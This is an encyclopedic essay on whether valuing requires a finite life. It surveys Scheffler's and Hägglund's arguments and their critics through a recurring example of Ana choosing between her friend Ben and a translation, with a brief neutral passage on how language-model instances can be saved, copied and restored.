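# Does valuing anything require a life that can run out?

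## What does it mean to say that valuing requires a limited life?

Philosophers disagree about whether a being must have a limited life to value anything. Some hold that love, commitment and virtues such as courage make sense only for beings who have limited time and can lose what they have. Others reply that people who never died could still love things and commit themselves to them, and a few add that they could do so without scarcity of any kind. The dispute belongs to ethics, though parts of it depend on psychology and the theory of choice.

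Ana has a free afternoon, which she can spend with her friend Ben or on a translation she has been working on for years. If she has ten free afternoons left in her life, Ben would like eight of them and the translation needs six, then she is four afternoons short. Every afternoon she spends with Ben beyond the fourth permanently takes one from the translation. If she instead had an endless supply of afternoons, and both Ben and the translation could wait as long as necessary, she could spend all fourteen afternoons on them, and today's choice would affect only the order.

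Because Ana's time is limited, spending the afternoon on one of the two means giving up some of the other, so she has to work out which matters more to her. It does not follow that the limit is why Ben matters to her at all. She may want to see him today simply because she is fond of him, and that would be just as true if she had endless afternoons instead of ten. The two camps disagree about whether valuing loses anything essential when choosing one thing no longer means giving up another.

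### Valuing, caring and wanting

To value something is to treat it as giving one reasons to act, feel and plan, beyond merely wanting it at the moment. Scheffler (2012) says in *The Afterlife* that someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, is prone to a range of emotions about it, thinks those emotions are deserved, and treats certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, Ana values her translation if she thinks the book is worth translating, winces at a clumsy line, thinks she is right to wince, and counts the unfinished last chapter as a reason to stay at home. The belief alone is not enough, since most people can name things they think are valuable but would never spend an afternoon on.

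Scheffler also sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. This gives some support to those who tie value to loss, since an indestructible thing doesn't need preserving.

People care about something when they are so attached to it that how it fares matters to them and guides what they do. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, contrasts caring with an idle wish to flick away a crumb, which a person may be quite willing to act on but would not mind losing at all. People who care about something want to keep wanting it, at least until they reach their goal. They see neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they try to revive it if it fades. Caring in this sense lasts over time, whereas a desire can come and go in an instant. Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, quotes an earlier remark of Frankfurt's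 that anyone who cares about something must think of himself as having a future. So caring needs a future, but the crumb example doesn't show whether that future must run out.

It is less clear whether someone whose responses have faded still values what they once did. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, imagine Barak, who once worked hard at his relationship and shared in his partner's ups and downs. He falls into a depression and stops doing almost all of this, but still sincerely asserts that he values the relationship. Barak no longer values it if valuing consists in dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, but he may still value it if valuing consists in an underlying mental state that normally produces those dispositions. The same uncertainty would apply to a very old immortal who no longer responded to anything she once loved.

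### Limits that are easy to confuse

"Limited" covers several conditions, and Ana can be subject to some of them without the others.

| Condition | Meaning | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Finitude | Having limits of any kind: of time, power, knowledge or resources | She cannot be in two places at once |
| Mortality | The fact that a life must end at some time | One of her afternoons will be the last |
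| Temporal scarcity | Having too little time for everything one has reason to do | She has ten afternoons and fourteen claims on them |
| Scarcity of opportunities | Taking one option closes another for good, whether or not life ends | Ben emigrates tomorrow and will never be within reach again |
| Irreversible loss | A loss that no later event can undo | A fire destroys the only copy of the translation |

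The fourth condition is what Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, calls structural scarcity. Mortality need not cause it, or any shortage of time. If Ben and the translation together needed only six afternoons and could wait, Ana would still die, but her death would not force her to give up either. Structural scarcity can also arise in an endless life, because Ben's departure tomorrow would make even an immortal Ana lose the chance to spend the same afternoon with him.

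Losing an option is not always a loss, either. Ferrero points out that opportunities can be scarce in his sense even when every option a choice rules out is so bad that nobody would pick it. And some losses involve no choice at all, as with the fire. Writers on the subject easily shift from one of these conditions to another. Ferrero finds Scheffler occasionally moving from the finitude of a life to the scarcity of time within it, and much of the later debate depends on distinguishing the two.

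### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that valuing requires a limited life can be read as a psychological prediction that beings without limits would in fact stop caring. Scheffler comes near this reading when he tells the interviewer Richard Marshall that much of the pressure to form values comes from people's awareness of how little time they have, though "much of" leaves room for values that would form without that pressure. A being without limits that went on caring would refute the prediction. Nobody can produce one, so the evidence has to be indirect. The obvious substitute is to ask people how they would feel, but their answers are poor evidence. Scheffler himself uses a thought experiment in which the earth is to be destroyed thirty days after one's death, and he concedes that conjectures about one's attitudes in such remote circumstances are of doubtful reliability and impossible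 to verify.

The conceptual version is more ambitious. It makes a limited life a constitutive condition of valuing, so that nothing counts as valuing without it, just as moving chess pieces about without rules doesn't count as playing chess. On this view, an endless Ana might spend the afternoon with Ben, laugh at his jokes and miss him afterwards, and none of it would count as valuing him. Observing her would not settle the matter, because nobody disputes what she does. A critic needs only one coherent description of a being who lacks the limit in question but meets the definition of valuing. The defender can answer that the description implicitly includes a limit or omits part of what valuing involves. Ferrero, who offers such a description, admits that conclusive proofs about what is conceivable are notoriously hard to give, and hopes at least to shift the burden of proof.

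There is also a normative version, on which endless beings might value things but would have no warrant for it, much as a person can fear a harmless spider. This version is false if there is a good reason to value something and that reason holds however long life lasts. Ben's kindness looks like such a reason, so a defender has to explain why it would stop being one if the afternoons never ran out. Some statements of the view are ambiguous between versions. According to the abstract of Scheffler's *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, people can "retain confidence in the value" of what they do only if they die. That could mean that immortals would lose this confidence, or that they would be right to lose it.

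Evidence for one version of the claim does little to support the others. If every immortal eventually grew bored, that would support the psychological version but not the conceptual one, since a person can only stop valuing things if she valued them before. The conceptual and normative versions are also hard to combine, because if nothing an endless being did counted as valuing, she would have no valuing that could be unwarranted.

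It also matters whether valuing depends on the limit itself or on knowledge of it. Scheffler tells Marshall that human lives are shaped both by the fact that people will die and by their knowing it. An Ana who will live for ever but is convinced that she will die at eighty would ration her time as a mortal does. If people form values because they believe their time is scarce, she would form them too, and her case would show that valuing requires expecting to die but not actually dying.

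### Kinds of immortality

The idea of an unlimited life is also ambiguous. Such a life could be endless, continuing through time without a last moment, or timeless, with no before and after and so nothing to postpone. Ferrero sets timeless existence aside because he is asking about agents who act over time. Most philosophers who argue about immortality have an endless life in mind, even when they write "eternal".

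In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of endless life. In the first, a person must go on living whatever she wishes. In the second, bodies no longer decay, but accidents and violence can still kill. In the third, a person can die only by her own decision. Danaher takes Scheffler's argument to be aimed at the first kind, and observes that most advocates of radical life extension hope for one of the other two. Ferrero notes that someone who could live forever but might be killed has far more to lose by dying than a mortal has, so she would have reason to take the danger very seriously.

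It also matters who else is immortal. If only Ana is, she will outlive Ben and everyone after him, and her unending life will be full of irreversible losses. If everybody is immortal, as Ferrero assumes for simplicity, she may never lose anyone in that way. An immortal can also be vulnerable. Ana could still be in pain, fail at her translation or find that Ben had betrayed her, unless one stipulates that nothing can hurt her at all. Even if invulnerable beings could not be brave, it would not follow that immortals who can be hurt could not be.

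According to Long's *Death and Immortality in Ancient Philosophy*, a human being who becomes immortal in Homer becomes a god, with a god's sphere of action. Ino, once a mortal woman, receives a prerogative in the sea and uses it to rescue the drowning Odysseus. The early Stoics distinguished being deathless from lasting for ever. They held that their gods do not undergo death as creatures within the world do, but will not outlast the present world-system, a view Plutarch thought absurd. A proof about an endlessly prolonged human life may therefore have little bearing on gods, or on anything else whose existence differs from a human one in more than length.

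### From Homer to the present debate

Homer's poems portray immortal beings alongside mortal people. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that people have no reason to fear death. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), traced the importance of things to people's understanding that they will die; in Rousse's reconstruction, limited time requires them to prioritize. Bernard Williams (1973), in *The Makropulos Case*, argued that an endless life would become tedious. Martha Nussbaum (1989), in *Mortal Immortals*, argued that human values depend on mortality, a position she later withdrew. Scheffler (2013), in *Death and the Afterlife*, argued that people can be guided by values at all only if their time is limited, and Martin Hägglund (2019), in *This Life*, argued that people can care only about what they could lose.

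People now raise this question about artificial intelligence too, because language models carry out long tasks under limits of time and budget but have no lifespan in the ordinary sense. A model consists of its weights, stored numbers set by training that anyone with the file can copy exactly. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto a computer and starts an instance, a running copy that handles one conversation or task. The instance processes text as tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so instances of the same model differ mainly in the text they are working on.

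An operator can save that text and use it with the same weights to resume the work a year later, or to start several copies from the same point. If a software agent were in Ana's place, with one afternoon of computing time and two tasks, the operator could save its state before the choice, let it take one task, then restore the state and have it take the other. The end of the agent's afternoon is a resettable ending, one that someone outside can undo by restoring a saved state or running a copy. Restoring the state does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as sending a message to a customer.

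## Why does Martin Hägglund say that only what can be lost can be cared about?

In *This Life*, Martin Hägglund defends the conceptual version of the claim that valuing anything requires a life that can run out. According to Flenady's *The True Infinity of the Living*, he holds that being mortal is part of what it is to be a rational social agent.

Hägglund's main target is the religious hope for eternal life. He argues that nobody has reason to want such a life, because a person who could lose nothing would have nothing to care about. He leaves aside the usual atheist objection that no such life exists. In the second half of the book, he draws political conclusions from this argument and ends by defending democratic socialism.

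Hägglund has two arguments, which he often doesn't separate. One starts from the fragility of the things people love, and the other from the limited time people have to spend on them.

### The argument from loss

Hägglund does not number his steps, but the argument from loss runs roughly like this:

1. To care about something is to be committed to it, and being committed to it means doing what keeps it going.
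2. Keeping a thing going makes sense only if it could otherwise fail or end.
3. So people can care only about things that they believe could fail or end.
4. In an eternal state nothing could fail or end.
5. So people in an eternal state would have nothing to care about.
6. So nobody who cares about anything has reason to want an eternal state.

Suppose Ana keeps up her friendship with Ben by ringing him, remembering his birthday and apologising when she has been short with him, and that it would wither if she stopped. If a law of nature guaranteed that the friendship would flourish whatever she did, ringing him would no longer help to keep it going. But she might still ring to cheer him up, because his spirits could be high or low even if the friendship were indestructible. So the example supports a weaker condition than Hägglund's. For Ana's caring to guide what she does, something has to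 be able to go better or worse, but it need not be able to end.

Strictly, the condition concerns what the person believes. Hägglund writes that caring about a thing requires believing both that it has value and that it "can cease to be" (quoted in Alexander Douglas's review for *The Philosopher*). He adds, in an essay published with replies by Neuhouser, Ypi and Suther (2021) in *Time and Timelessness*, that people's understanding of themselves as mortal need not be explicit, because their commitments and priorities already contain it. This answers the complaint that hardly anyone thinks about death over dinner with a friend. It also makes the claim hard to check, since a person who sincerely denied having such thoughts would not count against it.

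The essay also discusses a 1975 article in *U.S. Catholic* that asked whether heaven would be boring and answered that souls there are busy with "eternal social concern". Hägglund replies that there can be no concern where nothing can go wrong. He goes further and argues that an activity is mine only if I have to keep it up. An eternal activity would go on whether or not anyone kept it up, so it would not be anyone's activity, and there would not even be a person there to be bored.

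This works only for an activity that cannot stop, and an activity can go on forever even though it could stop. Two friends might talk forever because each keeps answering the other. Their conversation would never end, but it would depend on them at every moment.

### Secular faith

Hägglund calls the attitude behind all caring "secular faith". In Morgan's interview with him, *The Time of Our Lives*, he explains that by "faith" he means sustaining a commitment, as when people speak of keeping faith with a friend or being unfaithful to a spouse. By "secular" he means worldly and subject to time. A person with secular faith in something thinks it is valuable and fragile, and the thing itself depends on what she and others do for it. A marriage, for instance, lasts only as long as two people keep it up. Suther's example is being a writer, which depends on what one goes on doing and on whether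 other writers and critics recognise it.

In Hägglund's vocabulary, religious faith adds the idea that the highest object of devotion, such as God or the Buddhist's final nirvana, exists whatever anybody does. He thinks everyone who sustains a commitment has secular faith, including religious believers, so he does not divide people into the religious and the secular. Brown (2019) therefore calls the argument an immanent critique, meaning that Hägglund tries to show that believers' own ethics of care relies on the finite time that their doctrine ranks below eternity.

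Robert Pippin, in *Limited Time*, doubts that caring involves faith. He argues that having a commitment is not the same as having faith in it. Parents care for their children because the children matter to them, whether or not everyone is going to die and whether or not the parents can protect them. If someone who loved him said she did so out of faith in the value of love, he would hope she just meant that she loved him. Pippin also says he agrees that nothing could be valuable to people if death were not final, but his example of the parents doesn't support that, since he calls the question of death irrelevant to their ability to care.

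He also finds it hard to see how the value of a goal could depend on his valuing it. A thing's existence can depend on people valuing it even if its worth does not. A marriage will end if both partners give up on it, but their thinking it is a good marriage does not make it one. The argument from loss requires only that the marriage could end.

Suther, who defends Hägglund, says that the ideas of choice, action and commitment would make no sense without secular faith, so it is not a worldview that a person could adopt or drop. On that reading, the parents in Pippin's example have secular faith simply because they look after their children, and the word "faith" adds little to "commitment". Hägglund's published reply to Pippin deals with Hegel and capitalism and does not address this point.

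### Natural and spiritual freedom

The argument from time depends on Hägglund's distinction between two kinds of freedom. He grants other animals natural freedom, meaning that they move themselves in pursuit of ends such as staying alive and reproducing but cannot question those ends. People have spiritual freedom, which is the ability to ask what they ought to do and to change their ends accordingly. A beaver can build its dam in a better or worse place. Ana can consider how best to finish her translation, and also whether to be a translator at all.

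Hägglund thinks all such questions come down to what one ought to do with one's time, and that this question makes sense only to someone who believes her time is limited. If Ana believed she would live forever, she could put off anything without giving it up, so she would have no reason to do one thing sooner than another. Her life would not be at stake in what she chose. Scheffler reaches a similar conclusion from the way people deliberate.

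But a question can matter without being urgent. If Ana lived forever, she could still wonder whether the book deserves translating, whether she is any good at it, and whether she does it only because her father did. She could change her mind and take up carpentry. Spiritual freedom is supposed to consist in asking these kinds of questions about one's ends, and none of them has a deadline. She would no longer need to decide how much of a limited lifetime to give the translation.

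The philosopher Greg Restall makes a related objection in *Finitude, Eternity, Love, the Good & Martin Hägglund's This Life* (2024). He points out that a child's choices matter to her even though she has no idea how long life is. She chooses between things she could do now, and some chances do not come back however long one lives. Hägglund could answer that a small child has only natural freedom, since she does not yet question her ends. That would explain why her choices lack one kind of significance, but they would still matter to her.

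It is also unclear how much of spiritual freedom the argument covers. Neuhouser finds six ideas under that name in *This Life*:

- setting and revising one's own ends;
- being attached to who one is and what one does;
- making something foreign one's own without destroying its otherness;
- recognising oneself in what one does;
- sustaining life in a self-directed way that one values for itself;
- doing things purely for their own sake, free of natural need.

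He asks whether one form of life could realise them all, and which of them are most closely tied to secular faith. The argument from time applies mostly to setting ends. Ana may recognise herself in a well-turned sentence of her translation, and this doesn't seem to depend on how many more she will write.

### Lifetime as the measure of value

Hägglund derives an account of wealth from the importance of limited time. He holds that a person's lifetime is what belongs to her most deeply. People experience some work as a sacrifice because they want that time for other things, so whatever frees their time makes them richer.

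His example is a village that digs a well. Suppose sixty villagers each spend ninety minutes a day fetching water, and the well cuts this to thirty. Together they gain sixty hours a day. But if nobody earns a wage supplying the water and nobody pays for it, the well yields no profit, and by the capitalist measure it has produced no wealth. Hägglund concludes that a society should measure its wealth by "socially available free time", meaning time people can spend on what they find worthwhile, with institutions that help them do so.

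Douglas objects that Hägglund relies on Marx but uses "value" to mean what people find good, whereas Marx used it to mean a commodity's power to command a price. Ypi shares Hägglund's socialism but thinks he says too little about who would bring it about and what would happen to the state.

The well example also shows less about death than one might expect. Villagers who never aged would be just as glad to stop carrying water if they disliked it and had something better to do. The only difference mortality makes is that each hour they spend comes out of a limited total.

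### Must the one who cares be mortal?

Hägglund often moves from the fragility of what people love to their own mortality, as if the first implied the second. He writes in the essay that what people do and love can matter to them only because they understand themselves as mortal. Suppose that Ana will live forever and Ben will not. She could lose him, and there are things she must do for him while she can. That satisfies the argument from loss. If both live forever, their friendship could still end in a quarrel, or because neither bothered to keep in touch. Many of the fragile things Hägglund mentions, such as love affairs, institutions and political projects, often fail without anyone dying.

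Kevin Schilbrack, a scholar of religion, finds a similar case in actual religious belief. In *Spiritual Values for Those Without Eternal Life* (2020), he observes that people who are reborn into this world again and again would be immortal but would still face moral choices, take risks and suffer. They could even share Hägglund's political aims.

The two arguments therefore give different verdicts on who can care about what.

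| Who cares | About what | Possible if the thing must be fragile? | Possible if the carer's time must be limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal Ana | Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Undying Ana | Ben, who will die | Yes | No |
| A mortal mathematician | Truths about numbers | No | Yes |
| An undying soul in heaven | God | No | No |

Hägglund links caring to mortality by arguing that a person must live in relation to her own irrevocable death, since otherwise nothing would be at stake in dedicating her life to anything. But an undying Ana could still lose Ben, who is mortal, even though an afternoon with him would use up none of a limited supply of time. Hägglund would need a further argument to show that her love for him was not really love.

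### Possible loss and certain loss

Hägglund's wording also varies on whether loss must be possible or certain. He says that people's projects "can fail or break down", but also that secular faith is devotion to "a life that will end" and that people have to believe they will die. The argument from loss supports only the claim that loss must be possible. Ana has reason to keep her manuscript in a fireproof box if a fire is possible, but she would have less reason to look after it if she knew that a fire would destroy it next Tuesday whatever she did.

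Death can be possible for thousands of years before it becomes almost certain. Suppose that Ana does not age but has a one in a thousand chance of dying in an accident each year. Her chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 per cent, and her chance of surviving ten thousand is about one in 22,000. If the risk stays constant, she is certain to die eventually.

Now suppose that medicine and engineering keep improving, so that her risk of dying is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. Her chance of never dying is the product of her yearly chances of survival, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on without end, which is about 0.81. She could die in any year, but she will probably live for ever.

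This Ana can lose everything she has, so she meets the condition that what she values can cease to be. She does not believe that she will die, because she knows the odds. If Hägglund insists that she must believe it, he has to explain why an 81 per cent chance of endless life should stop her from caring about Ben. The argument from time does not help him here, because a person who might die next year has a reason not to put things off, and she would lose it only if she were sure of having endless time. Both arguments therefore apply at most to people who are certain that they cannot die. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of endless life, and only the one in which a person must go on living whatever she wishes comes close to this.

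Douglas overstates Hägglund's claim when he asks whether it is really impossible to care about something without believing that it *will* be lost. In the sentence Douglas quotes, Hägglund claims only that caring about something requires believing that it can be lost.

### Loving what one cannot lose

Douglas's main complaint is that Hägglund asserts the link between caring and possible loss without proving it. A child can enjoy the sunshine, or being alive, with no idea that either will end. Augustine, one of Hägglund's main opponents, used the Latin word *frui* ("to enjoy") for the right relation to the highest good, and he thought the best good to enjoy was one nobody could take away.

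The child is not quite a counterexample, because she can enjoy the sunshine without doing anything for the sun, and enjoying something is not the same as caring about it. Hägglund replies similarly to Augustine that in eternity there would be nothing left for anyone to do. Douglas takes this reply to show that the argument depends on the unstated view that value comes from choosing and striving. Augustine did not hold that view. He thought that loving one's own striving was a form of pride, and that the goods people strive for set them against each other because they are scarce. An eternal good is not scarce, and he wrote that people feel more gratitude for it the more others share it. Gratitude is part of valuing, so if a person can value something mainly by being grateful for it, without having to keep it in existence, the first step of the argument from loss is too narrow.

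Restall imagines a mathematician who devotes her life to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. She has plenty to do. She studies number theory, goes to conferences, makes friends and suffers setbacks. Nothing she does can make the conjecture true or false, but her attempt to understand it can fail, and in Restall's telling it almost certainly will as her powers decline.

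Hägglund could say that she really cares about this attempt, which is as fragile as he requires. But she values the attempt because of the numbers. If she came to believe that she had been studying a mere convention of her department, she might well stop. Restall concludes that someone can have secular faith, with all its risks, even if what she is devoted to cannot be lost, though her relation to it must be able to fail.

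He adds that some things become safe once they have happened. A climber may fail to reach a summit, but if she succeeds, it will always be true that she climbed it, even after everyone has forgotten. Hägglund has a better answer to this. Her goal was at risk before the climb, and afterwards there is nothing left for her to keep up. She may be glad of the climb for the rest of her life, but she is no longer committed to making it.

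### Eternal life as an object of love

Schilbrack criticizes both the form and the target of Hägglund's argument. The argument is transcendental, meaning that it starts from something people undeniably do and works back to what must be true for that to be possible. Schilbrack points out that the theologian Schubert Ogden used the same form of argument to reach a very different result. Ogden held that everyone who acts presupposes that actions have some final worth, and he then asked what in reality keeps that confidence from being an illusion. Since the same starting point led Ogden towards God and Hägglund away from him, the argument can be no stronger than its description of what people do when they act.

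Schilbrack distinguishes five kinds of religious teaching, and Hägglund's criticism applies to two of them. One is what Schilbrack calls timeless repose, a static union with ultimate reality. Hägglund argues that nobody would be keeping this state going, so it would not be anyone's life. The other is everlasting fellowship, in which individuals go on acting and meeting each other without end. Here he argues that nobody would have a reason to act now instead of later. The criticism doesn't apply to religions that offer rain, healing or safe childbirth without promising eternal life, to thinkers who use "eternity" as a figure of speech for what is precious in the present, or to teachings of rebirth into this world. Schilbrack doesn't find either of Hägglund's arguments tight, though he thinks it worth asking whether eternity is desirable as well as whether it exists.

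Everlasting fellowship is the harder case for Hägglund. Schilbrack's grandfather, in his eighties, looked forward to being with his wife of sixty years again after death. It would be strange to describe this as a wish to stop caring. Hägglund can say that such a man wants his life with her to go on, and that a shared life is a finite thing two people keep up together. But the widower presumably also wants not to lose her again, and Hägglund has to maintain that getting this would take away the shared life he wanted.

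In a review quoted in *Mosaic* magazine's *A Philosopher's Specious Argument That Religion Must Be Eliminated for Democracy* (2019), James Chappel raised the general objection that religious people care about the world and other people all the time. According to Chappel, Hägglund answers that they are not acting religiously when they do. Pippin thinks this misdescribes them, because believers take a revelation to have shown them a good way to live, and someone kind only for the sake of the afterlife would not be a true believer.

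Hägglund's answer follows from his definition of religious faith. But if every act of care counts as secular, believers' caring can't be evidence against him, and his thesis about religion becomes partly a decision about how to use the word. Schilbrack objects to that decision because it makes prayers for a safe birth and sacrifices to gods of war secular, when most people would call them typical examples of religion.

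Restall instead distinguishes two ways a believer can think of finite life as incomplete. If a believer thinks its losses are illusions, Hägglund is right that she cannot take them seriously. Others may think that finite life is real and risky, but that people can properly understand its value only within something infinite. Christians who believe that Jesus felt real grief when he wept at the grave of Lazarus can hardly hold the first view.

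Martin Luther King is a test case for Hägglund's claim, because he trusted that God's justice would come in the end. Hägglund reads King's "God" as a name for norms that people have given themselves. Restall answers that anyone who cares about justice measures her own idea of it against justice itself, just as a lover loves a person and not her idea of him. He also argues that King still had work to do despite his confidence, because the long run may be very long, efforts in the meantime can fail, and a just community consists of what its members do. Similarly, a Marxist who thinks the revolution inevitable can still work for it. Restall admits that a God who limits every loss may seem to turn adults into toddlers in a playground, whose troubles are small compared with what the parent knows. He only begins to reply, saying that choices matter to toddlers too.

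Theologians disagree about how to answer Hägglund. According to *Reclaiming Heaven from History* (2025), most have stressed how much heaven resembles worldly life, with its activities and relationships. The article instead locates fulfilment in God, holds that this differs in kind from ordinary life, and argues that Hägglund fails to address it. It also turns his objection against him. It reads him as finding the meaning of finite lives in a kind of historical immortality, which it considers undesirable.

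## Why does Samuel Scheffler say that values depend on limited time?

Six years before *This Life* appeared, Samuel Scheffler reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Fear, Death, and Confidence", the third chapter of *Death and the Afterlife*. He argues that people take it for granted that life ends when they think in ordinary ways about the course of a life, about danger and about what to do next. Ferrero quotes him as writing that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all".

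Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, point to a footnote that supports Danaher's reading of Scheffler's target. Scheffler assumes there that a person either actually dies or necessarily lives forever, with no risk of death at any time. The Ana whose yearly risk of dying keeps halving will probably never die but always could. She fits neither description, so Scheffler's argument does not directly apply to her.

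### The stages of a life

People think of a life as a series of stages, from birth through growing up and physical decline to death. Scheffler observes that each stage has its own tasks and rewards, and that people judge accomplishments by the stage they belong to. In the IEET essay, Danaher gives the example of learning to read, which counts as an achievement for a child but not for an adult. Scheffler concludes that an existence with no beginning, middle and end could not be a life, just as a shape with no circumference could not be a circle.

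Danaher accepts most of Scheffler's case but doubts this part of it, because a stage of life can end without the person dying, as childhood does when adulthood begins. If Ana lived forever, she could spend eighty years as a translator and the next two hundred as a carpenter, and be a beginner and then an expert in each trade. Cutting a straight joint would be an achievement when she was a beginner and routine once she was an expert. She would never be middle-aged, because no point in an endless life is halfway through it, and she could not plan to retire while she still had time to travel. So she would lose the goals that depend on how much of life is left, but keep those that depend on what she can already do.

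Some philosophers add that a life is a story and that a story needs an ending. Ferrero replies that parts of a story can resolve without the story stopping, as harmonies resolve again and again in a piece of music that could go on forever. Death also often fails to give a life a satisfying ending. Oskam and Buben use Timothy Chappell's picture of a life as a rope whose overlapping strands are a person's projects, and they say death cuts the rope while several strands are still running.

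They also object that stages are abstractions. Following the French philosopher Henri Bergson, they argue that people experience time as continuous change, and that preparation for puberty, for instance, begins at birth. This objection is less damaging, because Scheffler does not need sharp boundaries. People can organise their lives around childhood and adulthood even if nobody can say exactly when one becomes the other.

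The larger difficulty is that the argument is about what counts as a life. Even if Scheffler is right that an endless existence would not be a life, he still has to show that someone with such an existence could not value anything in it.

### Danger, health and safety

Scheffler also argues that people understand loss, illness, injury, harm, risk and danger largely through their knowledge that they can die at any moment and will die eventually. Without death, he thinks, it would be unclear what these words meant, or what health, gain, safety, security and benefit meant.

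Suppose Ana cannot die but is otherwise much as she is now. She has migraines three days a week, her bones can break and her friends can let her down.

| Concept | What it would still cover | What it would no longer cover |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Her migraines | A disease that could kill her |
| Injury | A broken wrist that hurts and stops her writing | A fatal wound |
| Danger | An icy path on which she might fall | A threat to her life |
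| Safety | Protection from pain and violence | Survival |
| Health | Days without a migraine | A longer life |
| Loss | Ben's affection | Her own future |

Every concept on the list still has a use. Ferrero reaches the same conclusion about three kinds of loss: pain, disappointment, and the loss of standing that comes from betrayal or neglect. If Ben forgets Ana's birthday on Monday, she is hurt that day, even if he makes up for it on Friday and no matter how long she will live. Traditional ideas of hell are a starker example, since the damned cannot die but nobody thinks they have lost the idea of harm.

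Scheffler says it is not a trivial assumption that immortals would still feel pleasure and pain. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, replies that this remark makes sense only if immortals' brains would have to work very differently from ours. Even if Scheffler is right about immortals, the concepts of illness and injury would then lose their use because nothing hurt, and an immortal who did feel pain would still need them.

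Being mortal does add to the harm an injury does, though. Suppose Ana breaks her wrist and cannot write for four afternoons. If she has only ten left, she loses four-tenths of the time she could have spent on her translation. If her afternoons never run out, the injury delays the work but does not reduce the total time she has for it. Her wrist hurts for four afternoons in both cases. Scheffler is right that when people call an injury serious, they partly mean the time they lose to it, but the pain does not depend on how much time they have.

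Oskam and Buben argue that some harms would be worse for an immortal. If Ana were immortal and drove Ben away for good, she might regret it forever, whereas a mortal's regrets end when she dies. But Ana would have to remember him, and she might eventually forget.

### Having to choose

Scheffler argues that people have to work out which things are worth doing and caring about because they have too little time for everything. He thinks that ideas of value develop largely in response to this need, and that without limited time it is at best unclear how far they would guide anyone. He says that an immortal existence would contain "effectively, no human decisions", because people make every decision against the background of limited time.

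The philosopher Richard Wollheim made a related point in 1984, in a passage that Greene quotes. Wollheim thought that immortals would ask whether to do "this before or after that" instead of whether to do this rather than that. They would decide by what the present was a good time for, without considering how much they wanted each thing, and he adds that weather reports would become immensely important.

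With an endless supply of afternoons, for example, Ana might walk with Ben when it is sunny and translate when it rains.

But she would check the forecast only because she liked walking with Ben and wanted to finish the translation. Someone who valued nothing would have no reason to check it. Wollheim's immortals still have goals, though they have stopped comparing them.

Immortals would also still have to make some comparisons. Suppose Ana could spend every afternoon for ever with Ben, who always enjoys her company, or on translation, because there is always another book. She could see Ben every second afternoon or every tenth. Either way, she would spend infinitely many afternoons with him, but over any thousand afternoons she would see him five hundred times in the first case and a hundred in the second. To choose, she has to consider how much she cares about him and about her work. Greene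 adds that immortals might prefer to have good things sooner.

Having to set priorities also does not explain why anything ranks high. Suppose Ana could spend her ten afternoons with Ben, on the translation, or sorting buttons. The limit on her time explains why she has to rank the three, but it is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain why the buttons come last. They come last because sorting them is dull and does nobody any good.

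Scheffler could accept this. In a passage that Oskam and Buben quote, he says that awareness of mortality helps form people's ideas of value "from the outset". On this reading, nobody would have come to think that some things are worth more than others without being forced to choose. This is a claim about how people come to have values, and it conflicts with Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention before they understand much about death.

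Even if the claim were true, values need not depend on whatever first produced them. Ana and Ben may have met because they both missed a train, but their friendship does not depend on missed trains. Scheffler defines valuing as a combination of a belief about a thing's worth with certain feelings and reasons. This definition does not require ranking that thing against others, and Ana could value Ben in this sense even if her life never ended.

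Greene adds that Scheffler cannot base his argument on people's feeling short of time, since a misinformed immortal could feel that too. Scheffler has to claim that valuing would be inappropriate without a real shortage, and that the shortage must be of time alive. He concedes in another footnote that immortality would not remove every shortage of time, and Kolodny and Ferrero base their replies on the shortages that would remain.

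Oskam and Buben also accuse him of begging the question. If a human decision is by definition one that a person makes with limited time, then immortals make no human decisions. But they may still make decisions, and he needs a separate reason to think that those would not express values.

### Why death is still worth fearing

Scheffler thinks it is reasonable to fear death, even though he argues that values depend on limited time. Epicurus and Lucretius argued against this fear on the grounds that a dead person is not there to suffer anything. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, quotes Scheffler's description of a special kind of panic at the thought that the subject of all one's thoughts will cease to exist. A person can feel this panic without imagining that being dead will be unpleasant.

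Scheffler's conclusion is that people reasonably fear death and also need it, which he calls "strange and unsettling", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Death and the Afterlife*. The two may seem inconsistent, but a patient can reasonably fear what an operation will do to her while knowing that she would be worse off without it. Unlike people facing death, she might hope for a cure that made surgery unnecessary. Scheffler thinks that nothing similar is possible with death, because a life without it would no longer be the life that people were afraid of losing.

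Scheffler tells Marshall that people who wish to live for ever usually want some version of their present lives to continue. He thinks this wish is confused, because the knowledge of death has shaped those lives throughout, but understandable, because it comes from love of life. The fear of death comes from the same attachment. Ana can dread losing her afternoons with Ben even if, as Scheffler believes, she values them as she does partly because they will run out.

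Each year, Ana might want one more year. Each wish is for a longer life that still ends, so Scheffler has no reason to call it confused. But if she always got her wish, she would never die, even though she never asked for an endless life. Scheffler could answer that she would not be immortal in his sense, because her next wish might always be refused. His argument would then give her no reason to stop wishing for another year.

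### Is time what makes values intelligible?

Cholbi traces Scheffler's position to the idea that people's personal values make sense because time moves from past to future and each person has so little of it. On this view, when people value something, they refuse to let the mere passing of time determine what matters. Cholbi contrasts this with the view that time is only the medium in which value is realised, so that every moment is as good as any other insofar as it offers an equal chance for something good to happen.

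Cholbi imagines people who think that only experiences have value and that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most value. They do not care about passing on their own values, but they would still hope that humanity survives, because more time allows more good experiences. Cholbi does not say which view of time is correct.

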